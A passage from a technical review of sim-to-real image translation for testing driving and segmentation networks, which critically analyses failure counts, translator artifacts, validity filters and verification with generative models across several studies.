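| Images | Autumn | Chauffeur | DAVE-2 | Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BeamNG | 2 | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| SAEVAE | 83 | 82 | 104 | 50 |
| CycleGAN | 98 | 94 | 82 | 80 |
| Style transfer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

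The number of clusters is a poor proxy for the number of faults here because Amini and Nejati clustered all the test images, including those that the network handled well. Taken literally, the counts would mean that SAEVAE exposed 52 times as many faults in DAVE-2 while the car left its lane 25% less often. Two clusters may mean that the network hardly distinguished one BeamNG road from another, while a hundred may mean that it responded to each kind of road differently. Translation artifacts could also add clusters. The table is reasonable evidence that two of the translators changed how the networks process the images, but not that they revealed more faults.

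SAEVAE, the best translator, adds little computing time. One simulated second took 1.94 seconds to compute without translation, 2.11 with SAEVAE, 2.72 with CycleGAN and 19.37 with style transfer. Dividing the added time by each translator's time per frame suggests that the networks received only about three or four frames per simulated second. At 30 km/h, the car would travel more than two metres between frames, so some of the events may come from slow updates, which no translator can correct.

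### Whether the vanished failures were false alarms

Amini and Nejati treat the extra failures on untranslated frames as errors of the test. They would be right if the Udacity images were photographs, but those images are also rendered. Their experiment shows that networks drive better on images that resemble their training images. It included no physical drives, so it can't show which of the failures that disappeared after translation would have happened on a road. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn in their mapping of the field that making simulated and real images look more alike does not establish that simulated and physical tests give the same result.

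A person outside the team inspected the translated images for missing or unrecognisable roads and vehicles and found none. The inspection covered the stored images but not those from the 100 roads, where a failing car produces views that ordinary driving never does.

The study's object-detection task uses real photographs from KITTI, but its results can't settle the question. On a scale from 0 to 1, the detector's average precision was 0.014 on the photographs, 0.0065 on the rendered copies and 0.0079 after translation with SAEVAE. Unless these figures contain a scaling mistake, the detector found almost no cars in any of the images, so the gain of 0.0014 is little evidence of how translation would affect a working detector.

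### Towards new conditions: 600 failures in 108 runs

Baresi and colleagues wanted to test networks in conditions that their simulator could not render. They used three diffusion strategies: instruction editing, which redraws the frame to follow a written instruction; inpainting, which redraws everything except the road; and inpainting with refinement, which then lightly redraws the whole frame, guided by its edges. A filter discarded any image whose road mask scored below 0.9 on OC-TSS when compared with the original's.

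The nine test conditions were chosen by how well an autoencoder trained on the networks' training images could reconstruct images from each one. Sunny, summer and afternoon were near the training images, autumn, desert and winter were further away, and dust storm, forest and night were furthest. Testing four networks with three strategies in each condition gave 108 runs of 2,000 simulation steps each.

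The diffusion models took 0.9 to 2.2 seconds per frame, and consecutive frames could differ sharply. The team therefore used distillation, in which a small, fast model learns to imitate a slow one. They trained 27 CycleGANs, one for each combination of condition and strategy, on 2,000 pairs of original and redrawn frames. A CycleGAN took 12 milliseconds per frame, so a test run with DAVE-2 lasted 16.0 minutes, compared with 15.7 without translation and 53 to 77 with the diffusion models.

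These totals combine the collisions and out-of-bounds events in the published results. Each total covers twelve runs of one strategy under one group of conditions.

| Strategy | Near | Further | Furthest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing | 35 | 124 | 252 | 411 |
| Inpainting | 12 | 24 | 61 | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 22 | 20 | 50 | 92 |
| All | 69 | 168 | 363 | 600 |

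The paper reports that the translated conditions revealed 20 times more failures than the simulator's own conditions. This compares total failures, 600 to 31, but the simulator's own conditions had fewer runs, and the paper doesn't say how many. If there were four conditions, such as rain, snow, fog and night, the four networks would have had 16 runs, with an average of 1.9 failures per run. The translated conditions averaged 5.6, so translation would have roughly tripled the failure rate.

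The counts also include the same weakness many times. In the furthest conditions with instruction editing, the network Epoch failed 80 times in three runs, in 35 of the track's 40 sectors. A network that fails almost everywhere can no longer follow the road in those pictures, so its 80 failures may all have one cause, which could be the condition or the translator.

### How many of the 600 may be artifacts

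Instruction editing was used in a third of the runs but produced 69% of the failures. People also rated its images the least realistic, and the filter rejected about 48% of them, compared with 12% for inpainting with refinement and under 1% for inpainting alone. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that unrealistic images may mislead a network even when the road has the right shape.

If instruction editing had caused only as many failures as the average of the other two strategies, the total would have been about 284. The other 316 failures, just over half of the actual total, therefore depend on the choice of strategy. Some of them may be real failures rather than artifacts, because the other strategies may be too mild. Inpainting, for example, keeps the original road, so a "night" test still has a daylit road and might miss a real weakness in the dark.

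The autoencoder's reconstruction error, which measures distance from the training images, was similar for instruction editing in the near conditions (0.074), inpainting in the furthest (0.078) and refinement in the furthest (0.082). The strategies produced 35, 61 and 50 failures respectively in these conditions, so instruction editing produced the fewest failures when its images stayed close to the training images. Most of its failures occurred as its error rose to 0.218. However, a realistic dust storm and a badly garbled image both raise this error, so it can't distinguish difficult conditions from damaged images.

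The steering records are ambiguous too. Under most translated conditions, the three convolutional networks steered more smoothly than usual but drifted further from the lane centre. For Epoch, the measure of abrupt steering fell to 0.41 of its normal value in the furthest conditions with instruction editing. A network would steer like this if it had stopped responding to the road, either because the condition was unfamiliar or because the translator had blurred the edges it normally follows.

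Some evidence suggests that the failures are partly genuine. When Baresi and colleagues added translated images to the training data and retrained the networks, misbehaviour in the simulator's own conditions fell by 35% on average and by up to 82% in fog. Training on meaningless distortions would be less likely to help with rendered fog. But varied training images often make networks more robust even when the images are unrealistic, and the team doesn't report a comparison with a network that had the extra training without translated images.

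In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) reviewed 38 ways of altering driving images and excluded both CycleGAN and style transfer from their tests. They judged that CycleGAN works only on frames like those it trained on, and that style transfer distorts textures and colours too much for the failures it causes to be relevant. The objection to CycleGAN applies less to Baresi and colleagues, who trained a separate model for each condition on frames from the simulator they tested in. It still applies when a failing car reaches a view missing from the training frames.

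### What the human check says about the filter

Baresi and colleagues also asked people whether the original and redrawn images in each of 108 pairs showed the same road. They chose half the pairs from those the filter had accepted and half from those it had rejected. At least two thirds of the raters agreed on 87 pairs.

| Filter's decision | People: same road | People: different road |
|---|---|---|
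| Accepted | 48 | 3 |
| Rejected | 16 | 20 |

The paper reports that 3% of the pairs, 3 of 87, had invalid images that passed the filter. But a tester uses only accepted images, and 3 of those 51 were invalid, or 6%. With so few pairs, the true share of invalid images among accepted ones could plausibly be between 2% and 16%. The filter accepted 3 of the 23 pairs in which people found a different road, or 13%.

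The table leaves out the 21 pairs that raters disagreed on. The filter accepted 3 of these and rejected 18, so the images it rejected were also harder for people to judge. If all three disputed acceptances were wrong, 6 of 54 accepted images (11%) would be invalid.

Because the sample was balanced by design, the proportions in the whole table don't describe the images that a strategy actually generates. Each row can still be applied separately. For instruction editing, the filter accepts about 52% of images and rejects 48%. If the rows hold for that strategy, the share of its raw images with a wrong road is

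$$0.52 \times \tfrac{3}{51} + 0.48 \times \tfrac{20}{36} \approx 0.30 .$$

Filtering would then reduce the share of bad images from 30% to 6%. Whether 6% is low enough depends on whether those images are scattered through a run or concentrated at one bend. The survey used separate images, so it can't show which is the case.

The raters judged only the shape of the road and the direction of the turn, so an image with the right outline but a missing centre line would pass both the filter and the survey. The images they rated came from the diffusion models, but the distilled CycleGANs produced the frames in the closed-loop runs. The filter also applies to those frames, but regenerating a rejected one doesn't help, because a CycleGAN returns the same output for the same frame, whereas a diffusion model can start again from new noise. The paper doesn't report how often the filter rejected CycleGAN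 frames during a run or what the network received instead.

### Red lights in CARLA

Baresi and colleagues then tried the method in the CARLA simulator with InterFuser, a driving system that combines three cameras with a laser scanner. InterFuser committed no infractions in ten city scenarios without translation, but it ran 25 red lights and hit 3 vehicles with the nine translated conditions.

If each condition covered all ten scenarios, there were 90 translated runs and 10 untranslated ones. At a rate of 3 collisions in 90 runs, ten runs would contain no collision about 70% of the time, so the collisions might have nothing to do with translation. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the red-light infractions. At the translated rate, ten runs would average nearly three infractions and, if infractions were independent, would have none only about 6% of the time.

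The translator could have caused these red-light infractions by changing the color of the lights. For CARLA, the filter compares separate masks for the road, pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights. A mask records which pixels belong to a traffic light, but not the light's color, so the masks still match perfectly if the translator turns a red light green. The light is still red in the simulator, which counts an infraction when InterFuser drives on.

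The inpainting stage protects the traffic lights, so the CycleGAN's training images should have shown them in the right colours. But the CycleGAN redraws the whole frame without a mask to protect the lamps, and a distant lit lamp covers so few pixels that it contributes almost nothing to the training loss. The laser scanner can't correct a wrong colour because it doesn't measure the colour of a lamp. Testers could look for wrong lamp colours in the frames before each of the 25 infractions, but the paper reports no such check.

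The translator changes only the camera images, so in a dust storm the cameras show dust while the scanner measures clear air. Real dust would affect both sensors, and a system that combines their data may react differently when they disagree.

### A lane-keeping assistant on a copied test track

An earlier CARLA study translates images in the same direction as Amini and Nejati's but uses real photographs. In *Effects of Sim2Real Image Translation on Lane Keeping Assist System*, Pahk, Shim and colleagues (2022) rebuilt a Korean proving ground in CARLA and tested the lane-keeping software of a modified Hyundai Ioniq. The software marks the lane lines with a segmentation network and steers towards points in the middle of the lane.

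Their translator, a variant of DCLGAN, keeps content in place by requiring each small output patch to resemble the input patch at the same position more than it resembles other patches. With the default settings, it still distorted the lane and produced nearly identical pictures for different frames. The team tried four weights for the patch comparison and kept the one that best preserved edges in the road area. The scores ranged only from 0.403 to 0.451, where 1 means identical, so the choice was not clear-cut.

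Lane-marking accuracy was 82.9% on untranslated frames, 84.9% on translated frames and 89.7% on photographs, so translation closed about 30% of the gap between untranslated frames and photographs. In the closed-loop tests, the car completed every lap with translation and failed twice without it. The paper reports the success rate without translation as both 71.4% and 80%, consistent with two failures in seven laps or in ten. If there were ten laps in each condition and translation had no effect, both failures would occur in the untranslated laps about 24% of the time. With translation, the car also stayed closer to the lane centre on steep bends, but not on gentle ones.

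In another test, the car started off-centre on a straight road and had two minutes to return to its lane. It ran twice from each of ten starting positions, once with plain frames and once with translated frames, so the two outcomes can be compared for each position.

| Starting position | Plain | Translated |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m right | Fails | Fails |
| 1.4 m right | Fails | Recovers |
| 0.9 to 1.3 m right (3 starts) | Recovers | Recovers |
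| 0.9 m left | Recovers | Recovers |
| 1.2 m left | Fails | Recovers |
| 1.3 m left | Fails | Recovers |
| 1.4 and 1.5 m left (2 starts) | Fails | Fails |

Three of the six failures remained after translation, and no new ones appeared. The paper's text also lists the run that started 1.3 metres to the left as a failure after translation, which would mean four remained. The failures that disappeared were at the edge of what the car could recover from, where slightly clearer lane lines would be expected to help.

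Pahk and colleagues attribute the improvement to the lane markings. CARLA's lines were faint and cracked, while those on the real track were bold, and the translator redrew the simulated lines to match. That correction is justified on this track, but on a road with worn paint the same translator would remove the cause of a genuine failure. They conclude that translation made the driving more realistic, but they measured path errors from the lane centre, not from the real car's path, and the recovery test has no real-world counterpart.

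### A street in Munich and a printed mat

*Cam2Sim* includes a real drive along the same road, which these studies lack. It uses Gaussian splatting rather than image translation. Gaussian splatting rebuilds a scene from recorded photographs as a cloud of coloured blobs and renders it from new positions. A DAVE-2 network steered a Volkswagen Passat along 450 metres of residential street at 20 km/h, then drove a copy of the street in CARLA, three times under each condition.

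| Images | Failed runs | Share of the street completed |
|---|---|---|
| Real camera | 0 of 3 | 100% |
| Plain CARLA | 3 of 3 | 20–23% |
| Rebuilt from photographs | 0 of 3 | 100% |

On this street, the failures in plain CARLA were false alarms, and better images removed them. Although the outcomes then matched, the simulated car still drove differently from the real one. With the rebuilt images, 67% of its recorded positions lay outside the corridor around the real car's path, by about half a metre on average, which could have turned a pass into a crash on a narrower street. Because the real car never failed, the experiment also can't show whether a real failure would still occur with the rebuilt images.

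Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer (2026), in *A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used a miniature car on a printed road mat and a simulated copy of it. They trained image translators on matched pairs of simulated and real frames. A driving network trained on real images strayed an average of 28.0 centimetres from its route in the plain simulator and 13.1 centimetres with the best translator. The paper reports no failure counts for this comparison.

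Couto and colleagues preferred the translator with the lowest route error. This suited their purpose of producing training images, but a tester who chose translators this way would favour those that make driving easiest, including any that hide failures. The camera's field of view had a larger effect than translation. Widening the simulated lens from 58 to 120 degrees cut the main network's error from 35.6 to 3.3 centimetres. The same network's error on the real mat was 6.1 centimetres, so a lower error in a simulator can mean that the test has become too easy.

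### Controls that separate network faults from translator faults

Comparing the total number of failures before and after translation can't show whether the network or the translator caused the difference. Testers first need matched runs with the same road, traffic and starting state. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a CARLA benchmark for unfamiliar situations, matches runs this way by pairing each altered route with an unaltered one at the same place and with identical traffic. For translation, testers also need to repeat the untranslated run to measure how often its outcome changes by chance.

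**Same-style translation of passing runs.** Testers can measure the failures a translator causes by itself by training a copy to translate frames into the style they already have. For example, they can split a set of sunny simulator frames in half and train the same kind of model to translate one half into the style of the other. They then rerun scenarios that passed, with the frames passed through this model. The picture should hardly change, so any failures beyond the chance rate come from the translator.

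Suppose 200 scenarios pass in the plain simulator. On a repeat run, 4 of them fail without translation, 14 fail with the same-style translator, and 50 fail with a fog translator. Of those 50 failures, about 4 would occur without translation and about 10 come from translation itself. The other 36 may come from the fog or from artifacts that appear only when the model draws fog. The same-style control therefore gives a minimum for the number of failures caused by artifacts.

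The near conditions of Baresi and colleagues are a rough version of this control, since sunny, summer and afternoon scenes should look much like the original. These conditions produced 69 failures in 36 runs. If the translators caused all 69 and caused failures at the same rate in the other conditions, they would account for about 207 of the 600 failures. For inpainting with refinement, the same calculation gives 66 of 92. These figures could be too high, because even a small change of season or light may expose a real weakness, or too low, because harder conditions probably produce more artifacts.

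Another reason to include passing runs in the test is that only they can reveal failures the simulator missed. Sohail and colleagues repeated both simulated passes and simulated failures on their physical rover. A team that translates only its failing runs can find failures that disappear after translation, but not new failures in runs that had passed.

A failure that recurs with translators of different designs is less likely to be an artifact of one of them. The number of failures reported depends on how many translators must produce a failure before the tester counts it. Suppose each of three translators preserves 80% of the true failures and makes 10% of the safe scenarios fail, with errors independent across translators. Counting only the failures that occur with all three would keep about 51% of the true failures and wrongly flag 0.1% of the safe scenarios. Counting failures that occur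 with at least one would keep about 99% of the true failures and wrongly flag about 27% of the safe scenarios.

| Rule | True failures kept | Safe scenarios that fail |
|---|---|---|
| One translator | 80% | 10% |
| At least two of three agree | 90% | 2.8% |
| All three agree | 51% | 0.1% |

Under these assumptions, a majority vote is better than a single translator in both respects, while unanimity discards almost half of the true failures. Real translators are less independent. The three strategies of Baresi and colleagues all passed through the same filter and became CycleGANs, so they could make the same errors. Amini and Nejati's three translators differ more and were tested on the same 100 roads. Comparing their results road by road would show which failures all three removed, without new drives.

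Closed-loop runs diverge once the steering differs, so their frames are hard to compare. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* avoided this in a test of video quality by saving the paths from closed-loop runs and replaying each one through two renderers. Replaying saved paths through different translators would give matched frames from every translator at the position where the car began to go wrong.

A simulator can save its state and restart from it, so testers can swap the camera frames just before a failure and leave everything else the same.

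1. Save the state two seconds before the car leaves its lane. Restart with the translated frames several times to confirm that the failure recurs.
2. Restart with the original frames. If the car still leaves the lane, either the network fails there regardless of translation or the car was already beyond recovery. An earlier restart can distinguish the two.
3. If the car recovers, restart with frames from another translator that has the same target style. If the failure returns, the style is the likelier cause. If it doesn't, the first translator is under suspicion.
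4. Combine the frames, with the original road in the translated surroundings and then the reverse. Narrow the swap down to the smallest region that changes the outcome, and check whether the content there exists in the simulated scene.
5. Make the same swaps in runs that passed. A seam or a sudden change of style can disturb the steering, especially in a controller that compares successive frames.

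For red lights in CARLA, the tester can restore just the original pixels of the lamp. If InterFuser then stops, and the translated lamp was green, the translator caused the infraction. If the translated lamp was still red but faint in the dust, the tester has to decide whether a real camera would have recorded it more clearly.

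## Searching for failures on translated images

The closed-loop studies tested fixed sets of roads and conditions. A search instead uses each result to choose what to test next, so it can find failures too rare to turn up in a fixed set. Testers can translate every scene tested during the search or only the failures it finds.

### Translating afterwards or at every step

Suppose a search tests the network on plain simulator frames from 1,200 scenes, and the network fails on 50. Translating only those 50 takes little compute, but it can't reveal new failures among the other 1,150 scenes.

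If testers translate all 1,200 candidates during the search, the network's result on each translated image determines which scenes come next. The search can then move towards scenes that are hard only in realistic images, but also towards scenes that the translator renders badly.

### The DESIGNATE loop

*Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2025) introduced DESIGNATE, which translates every candidate image. It tests segmentation networks on single images, without a closed loop. The main experiment uses images of city streets.

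1. Each candidate is a set of simulator parameters, here the position and orientation of the car in AirSim, Microsoft's simulator for cars and drones.
2. AirSim renders the view from that position and produces a label map with the class of every pixel.
3. Pix2PixHD, a high-resolution successor to pix2pix, turns the label map into a picture in the style of the Cityscapes photographs.
4. The network under test, DeepLabV3, segments that picture.
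5. The program compares the network's car pixels with AirSim's by intersection over union, and the search tries to make this score low.
6. A pretrained recognition network turns the picture into a list of features. If $d$ is the distance to the most similar picture in an archive of earlier finds, the search also minimises $1/(1+d)$, which favours new kinds of picture.
7. The picture enters the archive if $d$ is above a threshold. Otherwise it can only replace its nearest neighbour, and only if the network does worse on it.
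8. NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for problems with several goals, keeps the candidates with the best combinations of the two scores. It mixes and slightly alters their parameters to produce the next generation.

A run has 100 generations of 12 candidates, or about 1,200 scenes. A candidate gets the worst possible score if it contains no cars, if cars fill 40% or more of the frame, or if the camera is off the road. A filter for translator errors also rejects a candidate if the network scores more than 0.1 higher on the rendered frame than on the translated one.

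Because Pix2PixHD generates images from the label map, DESIGNATE can find arrangements of objects that are hard to segment, but it can't show whether a failure caused by a rendered shadow still occurs after translation.

### City streets and Mars

Attaoui and colleagues repeated the experiment with a network that marks rocks, sand, bedrock and soil for a Mars rover. They built the simulator themselves and trained the translator on real rover images from the AI4MARS dataset. The Mars score averages the overlap across all classes, and this version has no filter for translator errors.

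The experiments compared DESIGNATE with random scenes, with versions that dropped the diversity goal or the translator, and with two existing methods, TACTIC and DeepJanus. TACTIC changes the weather in real photographs and searches for the styles that the network handles worst. DeepJanus searches for pairs of similar scenes where the network handles one and fails on the other.

To measure retraining gains, the team added up to 900 images from each method to the original training set, trained for 100 more epochs (passes through the data), and tested on 500 real city photographs or 966 real Mars images. The table gives medians over ten runs of each method. Low accuracy on the found images means the search succeeded, while high accuracy after retraining means the images were useful.

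| Method | City: accuracy on found images | City: diversity | City: real images after retraining | Mars: accuracy on found images | Mars: diversity | Mars: real images after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DESIGNATE | 0.77 | 15.0 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 14.8 | 0.53 |
| Without diversity goal | 0.67 | 12.8 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 10.6 | 0.50 |
| Without translation | 0.84 | 12.9 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 16.8 | 0.46 |
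| Random scenes, translated | 0.85 | 11.0 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 11.4 | 0.49 |
| TACTIC | 0.82 | 10.1 | 0.84 | – | – | – |
| DeepJanus | 0.74 | 13.2 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 12.8 | 0.50 |
| DeepJanus, translated | 0.87 | 12.1 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 9.5 | 0.50 |
| Extra training only | – | – | 0.84 | – | – | 0.47 |

Before retraining, the networks scored 0.82 on the city photographs and 0.44 on the Mars images. DESIGNATE gave the largest gain in both settings. In the city it also raised the score at the 5th percentile from 0 to 0.34, so the network improved on some of the photographs it had handled worst. TACTIC made its images from 220 photographs in the set later used to measure the gains, which should have helped it, but it did no better than extra training.

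Many of the city failures were more severe than the medians suggest. In a quarter of DESIGNATE's archived images, the network didn't find a single car pixel. The images were also less varied than the method's description suggests. The paper gives the archive's distance threshold as 18, but almost three quarters of the pairs in the final archives were closer than that.

### The same search without translation

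In the city, the search found images on which the network was less accurate with translation (0.77) than without it (0.84). Attaoui and colleagues conclude that simulator images alone don't lead a search to the network's worst failures. But on Mars, accuracy was much lower without translation (0.32, compared with 0.49), which they attribute to unrealistic frames from a crude simulator. They thus treat low accuracy as a success in the city and as a sign of false alarms on Mars. Both interpretations may be right, but the accuracy figures can't establish either. With DeepJanus, translation raised accuracy in both settings, so across the two searches it made the failures milder in three of the four comparisons.

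The filter's definition raises another doubt about the city result. A translated image with a score of 0 can pass the filter only if the network scored 0.1 or less on the rendered frame too. About 180 images in an average DESIGNATE archive scored 0, so the network should have failed on the rendered versions of those scenes. The search without translation was looking for such scenes, yet at most about 60 of its images per run scored below 0.21. Either that search performed poorly, or the filter accepted images that its definition excludes.

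Real images give a better comparison. Random translated city scenes were about as hard for the network as real city photographs (medians of 0.85 and 0.82), which supports the city translator. Random translated Mars scenes were much easier than real Mars images (0.64 and 0.44), so the Mars simulator or its translator may leave out what makes real terrain difficult.

Retraining on failures found with translation also gave better results than retraining on failures found without it, at 0.90 versus 0.86 in the city and 0.53 versus 0.46 on Mars. Random translated scenes gave only 0.85 in the city, so translation alone does not explain the gain there. The study did not translate the plain search's failures afterwards, so its results can't show whether translating every candidate during the search works better than translating only the failures found.

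### Searching without labels

DESIGNATE needs a simulator that labels every pixel for the task. Many don't. PANGU, a simulator that space companies use widely, renders planetary surfaces but can't label rocks and sand. Attaoui and Pastore (2025), in *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth*, kept the rest of the loop and tried four substitutes for the label-based score, all on the Mars network:

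- Consistency under transformation. If a picture is flipped left to right, the network's label map should flip with it. The score is the overlap between the flipped map of the original picture and the map of the flipped picture. For a steering network, the command should change sign. A low overlap means that at least one of the two outputs is wrong, but a rock that the network misses both times goes unnoticed.
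- Resistance to noise. The program adds random noise to the pixels and measures the overlap between the label maps before and after. Low overlap suggests that the network's decision was fragile.
- Surprise adequacy. Here the score is the distance from the network's internal responses on the picture to the nearest ones on a training image.
- Uncertainty. The score is the variance over five predictions with random neurons switched off, averaged over all pixels. A network can still be confidently wrong, or uncertain and right.

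For the flipping and noise scores, the team first trained a copy of the network on flipped or noisy images so that the alteration itself would not cause errors.

The published formulas for surprise and uncertainty seem to lead the search to the wrong images. The search minimises its scores, but a small distance indicates a familiar picture and a small variance indicates a confident network. Attaoui and Pastore elsewhere treat a lower uncertainty score as greater uncertainty, so their software may have used an inverted version of the formulas.

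| Guide for the search | Accuracy on found images | Distance to nearest archived image | Real images after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping | 0.44 | 12.9 | 0.50 |
| Noise | 0.48 | 13.0 | 0.50 |
| Surprise adequacy | 0.50 | 13.4 | 0.50 |
| Uncertainty | 0.63 | 12.9 | 0.49 |
| Labels (DESIGNATE) | 0.50 | 12.8 | 0.53 |
| Random scenes | 0.64 | 5.9 | 0.49 |

Flipping, noise and surprise adequacy found images about as hard as those from the label-based search, while uncertainty found images barely harder than random scenes. The label-based search directly minimises the accuracy in the table, so flipping's lower accuracy probably means that 1,200 candidates are too few to come close to the worst scenes. The distances are of little use for comparing guides, because the archive accepts a new kind of image only if it is at least 12 away from the others, and the random baseline had no such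 rule.

The retraining gains over random scenes are small. Attaoui and Pastore stress the improvement in the worst cases, where the 5th percentile rose to about 0.20, compared with 0.11 after retraining on random scenes. But extra training on the original images alone raised it to 0.17.

These comparisons still used Pix2PixHD, which needs a label map as input. The team then replaced it with CycleGAN, which translates the rendered frame itself. The retraining medians were 0.50 or 0.51. They did not report accuracy on the CycleGAN images because a CycleGAN image may not match the simulator's labels. Instead, they grouped the scenes by their label maps and found that nearly every group contained scenes from both translators. The searches therefore covered similar scenes, but the grouping can't show whether the rocks in those scenes appeared in the translated images.

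### How selection concentrates translator errors

A search for images on which the network fails will also favor images that the translator has corrupted. If the translator erases a car that remains in the labels, the network gets a score of 0 for correctly finding nothing. TACTIC's sunny, night and snowy-night images had median scores of 0.80 to 0.90, but its rain and daytime-snow images, in which Attaoui and colleagues could see no cars, had a median of 0.10. Sorting TACTIC's output from lowest score to highest would have put these useless images first. TACTIC's median of 0.82 in the earlier table evidently excludes them, since only 5% of its images in the same data scored below 0.69.

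Suppose a translator redraws 10,000 random scenes and corrupts 2% of them. The network scores below 0.5 on 90% of the corrupted pictures and 5% of the uncorrupted ones. It scores below 0.1 on 80% of the corrupted pictures and 0.5% of the uncorrupted ones.

| Pictures selected | Corrupted | Sound | Share corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Score below 0.5 | 180 | 490 | 27% |
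| Score below 0.1 | 160 | 49 | 77% |

In general, if a share $c$ of all pictures is corrupted, and selection keeps a share $k_c$ of the corrupted pictures and $k_s$ of the sound ones, the corrupted share after selection is

$$\frac{c\,k_c}{c\,k_c + (1-c)\,k_s}.$$

This problem gets worse as the network improves. The network fails on fewer sound pictures, so $k_s$ shrinks and the translator causes a larger share of the remaining failures.

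A genetic search can concentrate errors more than this one-time selection does, because new candidates inherit the parameters of earlier failures. If the translator erases parked cars at one junction, camera positions near that junction are likely to fail too, and the search will produce more of them. DESIGNATE's diversity goal limits near-copies, but it also favors unusual images, and corrupted images are often unusual.

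The label-free scores are less sensitive to omissions. If the translator leaves out a rock, the network's outputs for the original and flipped pictures both lack it, so the outputs agree. These scores could instead favour strange textures that make the network's output unstable, and those textures can also be translation artifacts.

### Filters, retraining gains and inspection

A validity filter is the most direct defence. If a filter removed 75% of the corrupted pictures and 20% of the sound ones from the 209 worst cases in the example, 40 corrupted and 39 sound pictures would remain, so about half of the reported failures would still be false. Removing 90% of the corrupted pictures instead would lower that share to 29%.

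DESIGNATE's filter catches a translation that erased a car if the network found that car in the rendered frame. The team set the filter's threshold after looking at pairs of rendered and translated images. But the filter also rejects every scene in which the network does well on the rendered frame and badly on a realistic, uncorrupted translation. These failures are the main reason to translate images during the search. The filter also accepts a corrupted translation if the network failed on the rendered frame for some other reason.

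A shape check such as OC-TSS doesn't depend on how well the system under test performs. But when that system is also a segmentation network, the network used for the check may have the same weaknesses. It could then miss a clearly visible car and reject a genuine failure.

Attaoui and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may miss some errors, but argue from the retraining gains that it works. They reason that training on unrealistic images would have brought little or no improvement on real photographs. The gains are good evidence that most of the images matched their labels, since a network trained on thousands of mislabelled car pixels would be unlikely to get better at finding cars. They are weaker evidence about the worst images, because training can tolerate some corrupted images, and those may be the failures an engineer investigates. Untranslated city images also raised the score,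 from 0.82 to 0.86, so an improvement doesn't prove that the images were realistic.

A person can see whether the car is visible, and 209 pictures are few enough to check individually. For larger archives, Attaoui and Pastore suggest grouping similar images and inspecting about five from each group. Five randomly chosen images will all look uncorrupted only 3% of the time if half of the group is corrupted, but 59% of the time if 10% is corrupted.

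For retraining, Attaoui and Pastore recommend labelling the translated pictures by hand. This removes the mismatch between labels and pictures, because a person will not mark a car that isn't there. Inspection is less reliable for subtler artifacts, such as a texture that looks normal to people but misleads the network. It also can't show that the network would fail on a picture taken by a real camera at the same place.

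### Proof for a learned image generator

A search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) instead proves that an image-based controller keeps a taxiing aircraft on its runway for every image that a learned generator can produce. The generator creates each image directly from the aircraft's state, which is its distance $p$ from the centre line and its heading error $\theta$, rather than by translating another image.

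The generator $G$ also takes two numbers, $z$, which represent other variation, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. The controller $f$ estimates $p$ and $\theta$ from the image, and a fixed rule turns the estimates into a steering angle, $\phi = -0.74\,p - 0.44\,\theta$. Joining the generator to the controller gives a single network, $f(G(s,z))$, with four inputs instead of the 128 pixels of an 8 by 16 image.

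1. Divide the possible states into 128 by 128 cells.
2. For each cell, use a verification program to find the smallest and largest steering angles over all states in the cell and all allowed values of $z$.
3. Apply the equations of motion to these limits to find every cell that the aircraft could reach next. This calculation includes some cells that it can't really reach, but leaves out none that it can.
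4. Mark all cells outside the runway, then mark every cell from which the aircraft might reach a marked one, and repeat until nothing changes.

An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell can't leave the runway. The result for a marked cell is inconclusive, because the extra cells in step 3 may be responsible for the mark. Katz and colleagues proved safety for starting positions across the width of the runway, provided the heading error was reasonably small. The inconclusive starts on the runway were near an edge, with the aircraft pointing outwards. The team also proved that an aircraft starting on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

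Both proofs cover only images of the form $G(s,z)$. If a skid mark on the runway results in an image that the generator can't produce, the proofs don't cover how the controller will steer. The generator was trained on 10,000 images of a 200-metre stretch of one runway, taken from a flight simulator rather than a real camera.

Generator errors also affected the proof. In their first results, Katz and colleagues found that values of $z$ near the edge of its range often produced artifacts. They therefore narrowed the range of each number in $z$ from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8], which keeps 64% of the original combinations. A proof must hold for every image in the set, so a few artifacts can make it fail, much as they can dominate the results of a search. Narrowing the range makes the proof easier, but the proof then covers fewer images.

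To estimate what the generator misses, the team calculated the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce. The largest mismatch for the generator they used was a slight change in the angle of the runway's edge line. This measures how well the generator covers the training images, but not how well it covers conditions absent from them.

*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) states the assumption that would connect such a generator to a real camera:

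$$\sup_{s,\omega}\;\inf_{z}\;\lVert h(s,\omega) - G(s,z)\rVert \le \epsilon .$$

Here $h(s,\omega)$ is the camera image in state $s$ under conditions $\omega$. The formula requires every possible camera image to lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of some generated image. A proof would then have to cover all images within $\epsilon$ of the generator's output, since a small change in pixels can alter the steering. Katz and colleagues left such disturbances to future work. Testing a finite set of photographs cannot prove that the assumption holds for every image a camera might record.

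Verification can also target the generator. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark in which a generator draws a vehicle at a requested distance and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The task is to prove that the two distances match. Such a proof would rule out a vehicle drawn at the wrong distance only if the second network's estimates are correct.

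*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces the adversarial generator with a world model, a network that predicts what the camera will record. The world model reproduced unseen frames more faithfully than adversarial generators with up to 130 times as many parameters. The paper's verification procedure combines proof with a search for failures, and it reached a verdict on over 80% of the state space in a colour-image benchmark that had no earlier verification results. These verification results, too, apply only to images that the model can produce.

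## Comparing translated tests with physical driving

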